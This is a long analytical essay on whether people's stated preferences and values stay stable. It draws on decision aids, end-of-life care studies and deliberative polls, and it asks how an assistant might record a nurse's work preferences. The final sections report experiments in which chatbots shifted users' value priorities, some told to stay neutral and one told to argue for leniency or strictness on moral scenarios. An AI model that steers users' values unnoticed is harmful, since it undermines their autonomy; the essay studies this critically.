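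Witteman, Ndjaboue and colleagues (2021), in *Clarifying Values*, reviewed randomized trials of 43 exercises. Patients in the comparison groups got no exercise or were only encouraged to think about what mattered to them. In 11 trials, choices that conflicted with the patient's own stated values were 4 percentage points less common after an exercise (95% confidence interval 2 to 6), or about one fewer mismatch per 25 people. In 14 trials, the exercises also slightly reduced decisional conflict, by 0.20 standard deviations. This questionnaire score measures how much people feel uncertain, uninformed and unclear about their values.

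The exercises that most improved the match between patients' choices and their values used decision analysis. In these exercises, the patient rates how much each feature matters to her, and a program shows her how well each option fits her ratings. In experiments that Witteman published in 2020, adults imagined having colon cancer and chose between two operations. Decision analysis and dividing up points both made people feel less conflicted and brought their choices closer to their values. Rating scales and lists of pros and cons also made people feel less conflicted, but didn't bring their choices closer to their values.

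Part of this advantage may be circular, as Witteman and colleagues acknowledge. The program tells the patient which option fits her ratings, and the researchers then check whether she chose the option that fits her values. If she chooses the option the program shows her, she gets a perfect match even if her ratings were poor. The women who wrote reasons about posters would probably have passed this test too, even though they were later dissatisfied.

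The exercise can also influence which values people state. In trials about cancer screening, the type of exercise affected which feature of a test people named as most important, but not whether they intended to be screened.

In a trial of 894 women with heavy periods, discussing what mattered to them led fewer to have the more invasive treatment, while information alone did not affect their choices. In a trial of 99 people with advanced cancer, discussion improved communication about future care, but it also increased distress and did not reduce decisional conflict.

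In *Use of Adaptive Conjoint Analysis–Based Values Clarification in a Patient Decision Aid*, Yılmaz, Pieterse and colleagues (2024) tested a values exercise that adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers. The exercise helped people make choices that better matched their values, but it didn't make them feel clearer about those values or reduce their decisional conflict. An assistant therefore can't judge a reflection step just by asking the nurse whether it helped.

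### Decision aids and regret

Values exercises are usually part of a decision aid, which is a booklet, video or website that sets out the options with their benefits and harms. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, updated its review of these aids in 2024. The review, *Patient decision aids to help people who are facing decisions about health*, covers 209 trials with 107,698 people and 71 different decisions.

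Across 21 of the trials, people who used a decision aid were 1.75 times as likely to make an informed choice that matched their values. On 100-point scales, they also felt less uninformed (by 10 points) and less unclear about their values (by 8 points). But decision aids teach people about their options as well as asking them to reflect, and knowledge scores rose by 12 points out of 100. The main measure requires a choice to be both informed and in line with the person's values, so better knowledge could explain much of the improvement.

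Regret hardly differed in 22 trials. People who had used an aid scored 1.2 points lower, with a margin of error from 3.1 lower to 0.6 higher. I wouldn't take this as evidence that their preferences had lasted, because people may come to like whatever they chose, as the vacation study suggested. A difference in regret may also take time to appear. Witteman and colleagues mention a trial in which an exercise reduced regret, but only after a year.

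These pooled results do not show whether an exercise makes preferences more stable. Witteman and colleagues recommend that future trials report decisional conflict, the decision made, how well it matches the patient's values, and later regret. Researchers could measure all four without asking patients twice what matters to them.

### Do wishes about the end of life stay the same?

In advance care planning, people record their wishes for a time when they can no longer speak for themselves. *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time* (Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues, 2025) cites a consensus definition in which people define their goals and preferences for future care, discuss them with family and clinicians, and record and review them if appropriate. The record may be an advance directive, which doctors might not consult until years later, when the patient may be unconscious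 and unable to correct it.

Auriemma, Nguyen and colleagues (2014), in *Stability of end-of-life preferences*, found 24 studies from which they could calculate the percentage of preferences that stayed the same. In 17 of these, it was more than 70%. Preferences to refuse treatment were generally more stable than preferences to receive it.

A later American survey seems consistent with this. In *National End-of-Life-Treatment Preferences are Stable Over Time*, Skolarus, Lin and colleagues (2022) compared older adults' answers in 2012 and 2018 on whether they would want life-prolonging treatment if they were dying. When the question described severe disability, 86% gave the same answer both times, compared with 76% when it described severe pain.

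These percentages overstate how stable preferences are, because most people refuse treatment in both scenarios. In the national sample, about 27% would accept it in the pain scenario. If everyone had answered at random, with each scenario's odds of accepting, 60% would still have given the same answer twice in the pain scenario and 73% in the disability scenario. Refusals also look steadier partly because they are more common. Of those who refused treatment in the pain scenario in 2012, 86% refused again. If the people who answered twice resembled the national sample, only about half of those who accepted treatment in 2012 accepted it again.

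Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached the opposite conclusion from Auriemma and colleagues. They reviewed 25 studies published since 2014, and in 10 of them at least half of the patients changed their wishes at least once.

One of the 10 was a randomized trial of advance care planning in Singapore. *Instability in End-of-Life Care Preference Among Heart Failure Patients* (Malhotra, Hu and colleagues, 2020) analyzed interviews with 200 of its patients, held every four months for up to two years, and found that 64% changed the type of care they wanted at least once. A second analysis, *Instability in Preference for Place of Death Among Patients* (Malhotra, Bundoc and colleagues, 2021), found that 66% changed where they wanted to die. Neither kind of change went consistently in one direction.

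Preferences were steadier in an American trial of patients being assessed for a permanent heart pump. In *Changes over Time in Patient Stated Values and Treatment Preferences*, Knoepke, Chaussee and colleagues (2022) found that 18% of patients changed their minds within a month about whether they wanted the pump, most often from "unsure" to wanting it.

| People and question | Times asked | Period | Never changed their answer |
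|---|---|---|---|
| Older Americans, treatment if severely disabled | 2 | 6 years | 86% |
| Older Americans, treatment if in severe pain | 2 | 6 years | 76% |
| Americans considering a heart pump | 2 | 1 month | 82% |
| Heart failure patients in Singapore, type of care | up to 7 | up to 2 years | 36% |
| Heart failure patients in Singapore, place of death | up to 7 | up to 2 years | 34% |

The Singapore patients were much sicker than most people in the national survey, but they also had more chances to change their answers. A patient who gives one unusual answer in seven interviews counts as unstable even if she changes back. Suppose her preference is fixed, but she gives a different answer 10% of the time, a rate within the range from the kidney studies. The chance that her answers differ is 18% over two interviews (2 × 0.9 × 0.1) and 52% over seven (1 − 0.9⁷ − 0.1⁷).

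In this example, each extra interview adds about 7 percentage points to the share of people who seem unstable. Murali and colleagues found the same increase across the 15 better studies in their review, though the margin of error runs from 2 to 12 points. Counting everyone who ever changed can't distinguish a patient who wavers from one who has changed her mind for good, though the matching increase doesn't prove that the changes were noise.

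Murali and colleagues found that broad goals changed about as often as preferences for particular kinds of care. In *The stability of care preferences following acute illness*, researchers asked frail older people three times over 24 weeks how important six aims were to them. Most consistently rated five of the six as important, including comfort and independence. But recording that both are important doesn't help a doctor when a treatment offers one at the expense of the other.

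### Does planning make wishes steadier?

Auriemma and colleagues found that people who had done advance care planning had more stable preferences. Planning may have stabilized their preferences, or people whose preferences were already stable may have been more likely to plan. Someone who has been certain for years that she never wants a ventilator has less reason to put off the paperwork than someone who can't decide. People with more education also had more stable preferences, and they may be more likely to plan.

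The association isn't consistent either. Murali and colleagues found two studies of earlier planning among seriously ill patients. In one, patients who had already planned were more likely to change where they wanted to die. The other found no association.

Randomized trials could show whether planning makes people's preferences more stable, but few have measured preferences repeatedly. Murali and colleagues cite three studies that found no significant link between planning and change in preferences, but two of them are analyses of the same Singapore trial. The third is the heart-pump trial, which tested a decision aid, so only the Singapore trial tested a planning program. With 200 patients to analyze, it could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points in either direction.

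*Pandemic Effects on Stability of End-of-Life Preferences and Patient-Surrogate Dyad Congruence* (2024) uses data from another randomized trial to follow 110 dialysis patients, who stated their goals of care twice before the COVID-19 lockdown and twice afterward. More patients in the planning group chose comfort care only, and the pandemic did not alter that effect. The share of patients choosing comfort care stayed about the same over time.

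Yet Murali and colleagues count this study among those in which at least half of the patients changed their wishes. Many patients must have changed in opposite directions while the totals stayed the same. Planning may have caused a lasting shift in the group's average without making any individual's answer more reliable.

Larger trials have tended not to measure the stability of preferences. *Advance care planning in patients with advanced cancer* describes a trial with 1,117 patients in 23 European hospitals. Its outcomes included quality of life, symptoms and coping, but not whether patients' preferences stayed the same.

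It is also unclear whether planning leads to the care patients want. According to a policy brief from Duke-NUS Medical School, end-of-life care in the Singapore trial followed the preferences of 35% of the patients who died in the planning group and 44% of those who died in the comparison group. Only 89 patients had died, and the difference was not statistically significant.

### Illness or the interview

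A patient's wishes may change because his health has changed or because the planning exercise influenced him. Suppose a man with heart failure says in January that he wants doctors to attempt resuscitation. By June he has spent three weeks in intensive care and no longer wants it. His first answer may have been right at the time, but it is now out of date. Another man watches a film about resuscitation in January and changes his answer that afternoon. His heart is no worse than it was that morning, so the film probably changed his mind, either by teaching him something or by frightening him.

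Researchers can measure the second kind of change by randomly assigning patients to different interviews. *Association of Communication Interventions to Discuss Code Status With Patient Decisions* describes El-Jawahri and colleagues' 2016 trial of 246 patients hospitalized with advanced heart failure. All of them heard a description of the possible goals of care, and half also watched a six-minute video and received a checklist. In the video group, 68% preferred to forgo resuscitation, compared with 35% of the others. Both groups had the same illness, so the 33-percentage-point difference came from the video and checklist. The video group also scored higher on a knowledge test (4.1 compared with 3.0), so some may have changed their minds because they understood resuscitation better.

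The effect of illness is harder to isolate because researchers can't randomly assign people to get sicker. Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent relationship between changes in health and changes in preferences in the nine studies that examined it. Murali and colleagues did find links with health, including recent hospital stays, as well as with depression and how well patients understood their prognosis. A patient who learns that her disease is incurable may change her wishes even though her physical condition is the same.

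People sometimes seem to change what they say they value when their options change. In the heart-pump trial, patients marked a point on a line from doing everything to live longer to living with whatever time they had left, without major surgery or dependence on a machine. Knoepke and colleagues scored the marks from 1 to 10, and 28% of patients moved by at least two points within a month. The odds of moving that far were about 3.5 times as high among patients whom doctors had ruled ineligible for the pump, with a margin of error from 1.1 to 11.3. These patients may have reconsidered what they wanted, or they may have been coming to accept what they couldn't have. If a back injury rules out extra shifts and the nurse then says she cares less about income, the assistant should likewise record the injury next to her new number.

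## Giving people balanced information and a group to discuss it with

The video about resuscitation taught heart patients things that questioning could not have drawn out of them. The nurse may also lack information, such as what agency work would do to her pension or why a colleague with the same mortgage gave up nights. If she has time to think, gets balanced information and hears opposing arguments before she answers, her answer is a considered view.

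Political scientists have collected considered views from hundreds of people at a time, and have sometimes questioned the same people again months later. They ask about public policy rather than working hours, but their follow-ups are among the few large tests of whether considered views last.

### Why a considered view might last

The usual reason to expect a considered view to last comes from the elaboration likelihood model, a theory of persuasion that the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s. In this model, people sometimes change their minds by thinking through arguments and sometimes by using a shortcut, such as liking the speaker. Opinions formed through careful thought should last longer because they connect to more of a person's other beliefs. Someone who forgets one argument still has others to support the opinion, and has replies ready when people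 disagree.

In 1992, Curtis Haugtvedt and Petty compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. Persuasive messages changed both groups' opinions at first, but among people who enjoy thinking hard, the new opinions lasted longer and held up better against an opposing message. Researchers can't randomly assign people to enjoy thinking, though, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Also, the first message each person saw argued for only one side.

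Hall, Wilson and Newman (2011), in *Evaluating the Short- and Long-term Effects of a Modified Deliberative Poll*, point out that the theory gives no reason to expect balanced information to move a group's average opinion when both sides have good arguments. Two people can learn the same facts about nuclear power, and one may end up in favor because of the climate while the other ends up against it because of the cost. Others may become ambivalent. People who already hold strong opinions tend to notice the facts that support them and argue against the rest, so balanced information should mostly change people whose opinions were weak.

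### How a deliberative poll works

The organizers of a deliberative poll first write a briefing with arguments for and against each proposal, and a committee of people with different views checks it for balance and accuracy. A random sample of people answers a questionnaire before seeing the briefing. Participants then meet, usually for a long weekend, and the organizers randomly assign them to small groups.

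A moderator takes each group through the arguments on both sides without hinting at his or her own view. The group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another, and the panel answers them in front of all the participants. Nobody votes or tries to reach a consensus. At the end, participants fill in the same questionnaire again in private. Where possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without reading or discussing anything.

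This design tries to prevent discussion from pushing people to extremes. Like-minded people who talk together hear mostly one side's arguments and may adopt stronger opinions to fit in. Random groups and balanced briefings make the arguments less one-sided, and private questionnaires reduce the pressure to fit in. These measures don't remove all influence, though. Hall and colleagues mention one study of public deliberation where opinion turned strongly against a waste incinerator, apparently because some expert speakers were more persuasive than others. In another, the researchers attributed the shifts in opinion to persuasive members of the small groups.

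### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met at a hotel in Dallas for a deliberative poll called America in One Room, and 523 of them completed it. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, recruited the participants and a control group of 844. Over a long weekend, groups of about 13 discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor).

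Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized. On each of these, at least 15% of Democrats and 15% of Republicans had started at opposite ends of the scale, and most people who took a side agreed with their own party's extreme. Compared with the control group, the two parties moved significantly closer on 20 of the 26. Some of the changes in support were very large:

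| Proposal | Party | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | Republicans | 65% | 34% |
| Make undocumented immigrants leave before they can apply to return | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | Republicans | 23% | 62% |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 | Democrats | 82% | 59% |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

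The parties could move closer without both moving toward the middle. Democrats became more opposed to cutting the number of refugees admitted, but Republicans moved even further in the same direction. On a 0-to-100 scale of warmth toward the other party, Democrats' ratings of Republicans rose by 13 points and Republicans' ratings of Democrats rose by 14, while the control group's ratings hardly changed.

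### Ten months later

The participants and the control group answered the policy questions again in July 2020. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, combined each person's answers on the 26 polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). These are the participants' averages, with the share of the first change that was still present in July:

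| Issue | Before | Right after | Ten months later | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | 28% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | none |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | 92% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | 16% |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | 33% |

The last column doesn't subtract the control group's changes, so it isn't the retained share. This matters for health care, for example, because by July 2020 the pandemic may have changed people's views of it whether or not they had been to Dallas. For the overall score, Fishkin and colleagues report that the lasting effect appears to "wash out" once they compare participants with the control group. Either the control group had changed in the same way, or the remaining difference was too small to detect. CDDRL's *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation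 on Civic Engagement*, a summary from a Stanford research center, describes the remaining difference as significant compared with the control group, but Fishkin and colleagues' paper does not support this. Participants' warmer feelings toward the other party had also largely faded.

Fishkin and colleagues attribute the reversal to what participants went home to, including their usual friends and news sources and an unusually bitter election campaign. The weekend itself may also have contributed. People answered the second questionnaire just before leaving a hotel where they had spent three days getting to know a dozen strangers, so some answers may have reflected that setting more than the arguments they had heard.

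The voters may also have had too little time for the careful thought that, according to the elaboration likelihood model, makes opinions last. If the small groups spent one 90-minute session on each of the five subjects, they had less than 10 minutes per proposal, enough for each person to speak for about 45 seconds. The nurse would have only one question to consider, so twenty minutes might give her more time to think about it than the voters had for each proposal.

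### A gap in voting a year later

In October 2020, shortly before the presidential election, 463 participants and 710 people from the control group said how they planned to vote. Among participants, 59.5% chose Joe Biden and 31.3% Donald Trump, a gap of 28.2 points. In the control group the gap was 3.8 points (44.6% and 40.8%). This difference is surprising because political scientists usually expect votes to be harder to change than opinions about policy, and the participants' policy opinions had mostly changed back.

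Fishkin and colleagues attribute the gap to a "civic awakening", in which the weekend made people more engaged in politics and this engagement later affected how they voted. Participants followed the campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. By July 2020 they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress, although this knowledge had not improved right after the weekend. These differences were largest among people with policy scores in the middle range, who had started out less engaged.

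The evidence supports this explanation better for whether people voted than for whom they chose. The researchers estimated how much of the effect of attending passed through each intermediate step. Political knowledge, confidence in one's own opinions and following the campaign each helped explain why participants were more likely to plan to vote, but none significantly explained planning to vote for Biden. Moving left over the weekend did, but it added only about 2 percentage points to the probability of a Biden vote, or 6 points for people in the middle range. The full difference in Biden's support was 15 points. These estimates assume that nothing else influenced both the intermediate step and the vote, and random assignment to the weekend does not guarantee that.

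Another explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. PolicyEd's *Can Deliberative Discussions Heal Political Divides?* (2022) describes the control group as a separate random sample. The participants had agreed to spend a long weekend in Dallas, while the controls only had to answer questionnaires. Before the event, the control group's average policy score was already 0.33 points more conservative, a larger gap than the 0.27-point shift the weekend produced. The control group also had more white people, homeowners and people who had never gone to college.

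Party membership alone could explain part of the difference in voting. The share of Republicans was 5 points higher in the control group, and the share of Democrats was 3 points lower. If nearly everyone voted for their own party, this would make Biden's lead about 8 points larger among the participants, a third of the 24-point difference in his lead between the two groups.

Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same from one survey to the next, so people dropping out did not create the voting gap. That doesn't show that the groups were alike to begin with. A better test uses a model they fitted to the control group to predict votes from people's characteristics before the weekend, including their party, policy score and opinions of Biden and Trump. For most participants, the model's predictions were about right on average. Only participants with policy scores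 between 3 and 5 were clearly more likely to vote for Biden than it predicted.

Much of the 28-point lead, then, probably existed before anyone arrived in Dallas. The weekend may still have changed votes in the middle range, though participants in that range could have differed from the controls in ways the model didn't account for. The researchers also checked whether participants judged the government's response to the pandemic more harshly than the controls did, and found no difference among people with similar policy scores.

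The effect on engagement could matter for the nurse even if her answer doesn't change right away. After a good discussion of her working hours, she might start reading her payslips and comparing contracts, and months later she might want something different because of what she found.

### Follow-ups on other subjects

Some opinions have lasted better over shorter periods. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* follow-up on democratic reform surveyed more than 500 people and a control group about three months after an online deliberative poll on elections. These are the percentages of participants who took each position:

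| Position | Before | Right after | Three months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people leaving prison | 50% | 65% | 58% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% |
| Make each state's chief election officer non-partisan | 49% | 54% | 54% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters' eligibility | 49% | 72% | 59% |

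Between 43% and 100% of each change remained, again before subtracting the control group's changes. But the organizers chose to report policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group's after three months, so these examples probably overstate how well opinions lasted across the whole questionnaire. Three months is also much shorter than ten, so we can't tell whether people hold opinions about elections more firmly than those about immigration, or whether these changes would also have faded by the following summer.

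*The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* covers a 2021 online poll about climate and energy, with 962 participants and a separate control group of 661. Participants' answers changed significantly on 66 of the 72 questions, mostly toward doing more about climate change. A year later, participants who said climate was important to their vote were much more likely than other participants to want Democrats to control Congress. In the control group, whether people said climate was important made little difference. The two groups did not differ in this way on crime, which nobody had discussed. The poll may therefore have led people to connect their vote to their views on climate. But the weekend of discussion could also have changed which participants called climate important, so they may not be comparable with the people in the control group who did.

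In 2024, CDDRL took part in a similar poll of 430 first-time voters. Siu's *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters* followed up with them before and after that year's election and found "some persistent opinion changes", including more support for bipartisan solutions on energy and the environment. They also became more likely to vote. "Some" could mean a few questions out of many, so this finding adds little to an estimate of how much of their opinion change people retain.

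The Idaho study by Hall and colleagues is small, but it followed individuals as well as averages. In April 2009, 61 people attended a one-day event in Boise about the state's energy options. They rated five options from −5 to +5 a few months beforehand, at the end of the day, and again by telephone about eight months later, when the researchers reached 44 of them. Average ratings barely moved, except that support for nuclear power fell from 1.8 to 1.1. The researchers counted a change as substantive if someone switched sides, moved off the neutral midpoint or moved onto it:

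| Energy source | Changed by the end of the day | Changed over the next eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels | 30% | 39% |
| Hydropower | 24% | 17% |
| Nuclear power | 21% | 13% |
| Renewables | 5% | 5% |
| Conservation | 2% | 8% |

Averaged over the five options, about 16% changed in each period. If the event had given people firm opinions, fewer should have changed afterward. But the comparison is rough, because the second period was more than twice as long and some people split "fossil fuels" into coal, oil and gas when they spoke to an interviewer. The analysis also had no control group. A move from 0 to +1 counted as substantive, so ordinary variation like that in the kidney studies could explain many of the changes in both columns.

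The interviews suggest that many participants had made up their minds before they came. Twenty people said they had learned something but hadn't changed their preferences, and 11 said they had learned nothing new. Twelve said that new information had changed their minds. Of the 61 who attended, 21 had studied or worked in energy or a related field. This fits the prediction that people with strong opinions change little. Events at home also influenced people later. One man had halved his energy costs and still decided that conservation "doesn't pay", regardless of what the experts had told him.

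### Information or discussion?

Fishkin and colleagues argue that reading a balanced briefing without group discussion isn't enough to produce a considered view. They cite two trials that separated the parts of a deliberative poll. In these trials, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. Similarly, Hall and colleagues describe a British study in which people who watched a balanced film about genomic science did not change their attitudes compared with a control group, either immediately or four to nine months later.

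The Idaho event also tried to separate the effects of information and discussion. Only some people received a 35-page briefing in the mail, and some joined small discussion groups while others heard a talk about deliberative democracy. Neither the briefing nor the discussion made people noticeably more likely to change their preferences. But each combination had only 14 to 17 people, and all of them heard an hour-long summary of the briefing and attended the expert panel. We can therefore learn little from the study about what information does without discussion, or what discussion does without information.

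Discussion could change opinions for good or bad reasons. A Republican who hears someone at his table talk about a neighbor's undocumented relatives may learn something that wasn't in any briefing. He may also want to agree with people he has come to like. Because organizers assign people to groups randomly, they can test for this by checking whether groups that read the same briefing end up with very different opinions.

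Averages can also stay steady while individuals change their minds, as happened in several polls that Hall and colleagues review. In a Danish poll about the euro, between 7% and 28% of participants reversed their opinion, depending on the question, and the reversals had no consistent direction. In the first British deliberative poll, 30–40% changed sides although the averages moved only slightly. A trial of information without discussion should therefore compare individual changes with those in a control group.

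### A view that only has to last until the decision

According to Fishkin and colleagues, a deliberative poll estimates what the public would think if it had time, good information and contact with opposing arguments, and officials can treat that estimate as a recommendation about what to do. They argue that the recommendation doesn't get worse when people later forget the arguments and go back to their usual sources of news, just as a jury's verdict doesn't depend on whether the jurors still remember the evidence a year later. They accept that this fading is a problem for the more ambitious hope that deliberation could make society as a whole more thoughtful.

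The reply works well for a public consultation because officials can use the result once, soon after the event. They also use the group's average, which can be reliable even when individual answers aren't. Suppose individual ratings vary randomly by about 2 points on the 10-point scale. The average of 523 people would then vary by only about 0.09 points, while a single participant's rating recorded by an assistant would still vary by about 2 points.

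A personal profile has neither advantage. The assistant would use the nurse's number many times over a year, including in months when she may have returned to her old view. She would also be working the shifts herself, whereas the participants in Dallas stood in for a public that had never deliberated.

The reply would suit the nurse better if she had a single decision to make soon. Someone who must choose between two contracts on Friday can reasonably rely on what she concluded on Thursday, even if she would weigh pay differently by the summer. A considered view isn't proved mistaken because it fades. The voters may have returned to their old opinions because they heard only one side again, and the nurse might slip back into overtime because her manager keeps asking. She might want the assistant to hold her to what she decided after thinking it over, but it would need to ask her.

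### Policy opinions and personal preferences

People have little reason to study public policy, since one vote among millions is unlikely to decide anything. Researchers have found that many survey respondents even give opinions about issues that don't exist. People therefore have a lot to learn from a weekend of briefings. The nurse already knows how night shifts affect her, so balanced information about those shifts might change her answer less.

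The causes of fading may also differ. The Dallas participants went home to party loyalties and daily campaign arguments about the same issues. The nurse's decision about her evenings isn't the subject of a campaign, although her family and her manager may pressure her. Policy questions also involve other people's interests, which a diverse group can help someone understand. The nurse's colleagues can tell her what giving up nights was like for them, but not how much she would enjoy the extra sleep.

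People can also learn from experience whether a personal preference suits them, which rarely happens with an opinion about trade or immigration. A voter who changes her mind about the Trans-Pacific Partnership will probably never find out which of her opinions was better. If the nurse cuts her overtime, she will have a smaller payslip and more free evenings within a month, and her next answer may depend more on these changes than on anything she read or discussed.

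## Letting an AI system lead the reflection

A deliberative poll needs moderators, experts and a free weekend. An AI system can offer questions, information and counterarguments in a twenty-minute conversation, then turn the answers into a profile. This would be convenient for the nurse, but the system that records her answer would also influence it.

### Turning a conversation into a model of someone's values

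Blair, Larson and Law built a system of this kind in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025). In their first study, 21 people taught it what they meant by "respectful" behavior. The participants judged how a blue figure gathered apples on a small grid divided into four orchards, each with a different owner.

The system sorts many recordings of the figure's behavior into clusters and shows the user a typical one from each, so that the examples vary widely. The user explains why each is or isn't respectful. A language model uses these explanations to produce one list of features that seem to matter to the user, such as staying in one's own orchard, and another of features to consider. The user responds to both lists. If this changes the user's mind, they go through the examples again. Otherwise, they confirm that their view is stable.

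The system then looks for cases it can't predict. The language model reads the whole conversation and estimates the probability that the user would call a new example respectful (p) or disrespectful (q). Its uncertainty is:

U = 1 − |p − q|

Suppose the assistant did this with the nurse's shifts. If it estimated a 55% chance that she would accept one shift and a 45% chance that she would decline it, its uncertainty would be 0.90. For a shift with chances of 95% and 5%, its uncertainty would be 0.10. The assistant would ask her about the first shift and add her explanation to the conversation. Its model of her is a language model that takes everything she has said as input each time it judges a new case, and it never reduces her values to a number.

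After the dialogue, people labeled 50 examples, and the researchers tested the system on 20 it had not learned from. It scored 68% on a measure where guessing gives 50%, while a version without the reflective exchange scored 59%. In a second study, nine people judged dilemmas for a self-driving car. The system scored 65% with the reflective exchange and 53% without it, and the margin of error on the difference ran from 4 to 27 points. The system ran on GPT-3.5, so a current model would probably do better. But in the car study, a small neural network trained on 30 of each person's labels, with no conversation, scored 79%.

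These scores measure how well the system predicted people's labels, not whether the labels would stay the same. Blair and colleagues did not ask anyone to label the examples again days later, and their only check on stability is that the user says their view has settled. To support the claim that reflection makes preferences more stable, they cite earlier work, including the study of cars and phones by Hauser and colleagues.

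Part of the system's advantage may also be circular, because people labeled the examples after the dialogue. In interviews, several participants said that the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant. If the system suggests that it is respectful to collect garbage before apples, and the user adopts the idea, the system will predict the user's labels well partly because it helped produce them.

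An assistant could instead infer the nurse's values from ordinary chats, without a reflection step. Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tried this in *AI and My Values*, using a month of messages from 20 people. The AI's predictions matched the participants' questionnaire answers moderately well, but overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition. Even so, 13 of the 20 were convinced afterwards that AI can understand human values.

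### Chatbots told not to recommend anything

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested whether a conversation with an AI that has no position to promote changes people's value priorities. They asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas. In one, someone was deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city when their partner liked the city where they lived. After writing advice on each dilemma, people completed a values questionnaire.

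For the second dilemma only, the researchers randomly assigned 150 people to talk with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The AI's instructions called it a "thinking partner", named no values, and told it not to recommend an action, advocate for values or settle the dilemma. The other 50 people read a fixed AI text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

The questionnaire describes people with various aims, and respondents rate how similar each one is to them, from 1 to 6. The researchers split its 57 descriptions into three sets of 19, so nobody rated the same description twice. They then calculated a score for personal focus:

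personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10

Each value's name stands for its average rating, and the number before it is how many descriptions measure it. A positive score means that someone gives more weight to their own interests, such as success and new experiences, than to their relations with others, including tradition and other people's welfare. A negative score means the opposite. Someone who rates all three self-enhancement descriptions one step higher, and changes nothing else, gains 3/7 of a point, or about 0.43.

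All four groups had negative average scores at first. After the second dilemma, scores had risen more among people who talked with an AI than among those who read the fixed text:

| AI system | Shift toward personal focus | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | 0.31 | 0.37 |

These shifts are about as large as those in many experiments that set out to change people's values. They came mainly from people rating self-enhancement higher, and ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

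After the third dilemma, which took people about six minutes, the groups that had talked with an AI differed from the comparison group by −0.06 to 0.08 points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. But the shift may not have faded completely. Scores fell by 0.20 to 0.27 points in the AI groups and rose by 0.11 in the comparison group, and that rise accounts for about a third of the narrowing. Each difference also has a margin of error of roughly 0.26 points, so a good part of the shift could have persisted in any one group.

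The last questionnaire also followed a different dilemma, so the shift may have worn off with time, or it may have persisted only for the subject of the conversation. Someone who went back to the job dilemma might still have given more weight to the career. The nurse's assistant would ask her about the same subject again, so we can't assume the effect would disappear in six minutes.

### Why users' ratings did not reveal who had moved

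People rated the AI on seven measures, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in how far people's scores moved. With seven measures and 150 people, we would expect about 4.7% by chance.

One likely reason is that people were rating the conversation rather than its effect on them. The AI made no recommendation for them to notice or resist. People who only read the fixed text also rated the AI favorably, so a high rating did not show that someone had talked with it. Measurement error may also have hidden a weak link between ratings and change, because each person's change was measured with two different sets of 19 descriptions. Either way, the nurse could find her assistant helpful and fair whether or not it had changed her answer.

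The experiment can't show what caused the shift. The conversations required at least five messages, and people who talked with an AI spent about four minutes longer on the second dilemma. They may have moved because they thought for longer, because they had to put their thoughts into words, or because the AI raised points that the fixed text left out. No group reflected for the same length of time without an AI. The dilemmas also belonged to strangers, so the effect might be weaker or stronger when people discuss their own lives.

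Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models favor the priorities of Western, individualistic societies, as earlier tests of the models' answers suggest. This is a plausible explanation for why all three moved people in the same direction, but the experiment didn't test it by varying the models' values.

Other research also suggests that an AI can influence people even in a neutral role. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), the opinions of people who discussed an issue aloud with an AI shifted compared with a control group, even when the AI had not been instructed to persuade them.

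### Conversations meant to persuade

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the chatbot had a goal. In Hong Kong, 53 people rated eight scenarios from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promoted a relative who performed poorly. After rating each scenario, people talked with the chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again.

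For four of the scenarios, the chatbot tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if someone had answered above 5 and for strictness if they had answered below 5. For the other four, it chatted about something unrelated, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 people rated all the scenarios once more:

| Conversation | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
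|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Unrelated chat (the same 47) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |
| Argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Unrelated chat (the same 26) | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

Teng and colleagues report that the effects grew over the two weeks. For leniency, this growth disappears once we subtract the change in the unrelated scenarios. The shift was −0.47 points both right after the conversation and two weeks later, so the retained share is 100%. For strictness, the shift grew from 1.25 to 1.52 points, but the increase was not statistically significant.

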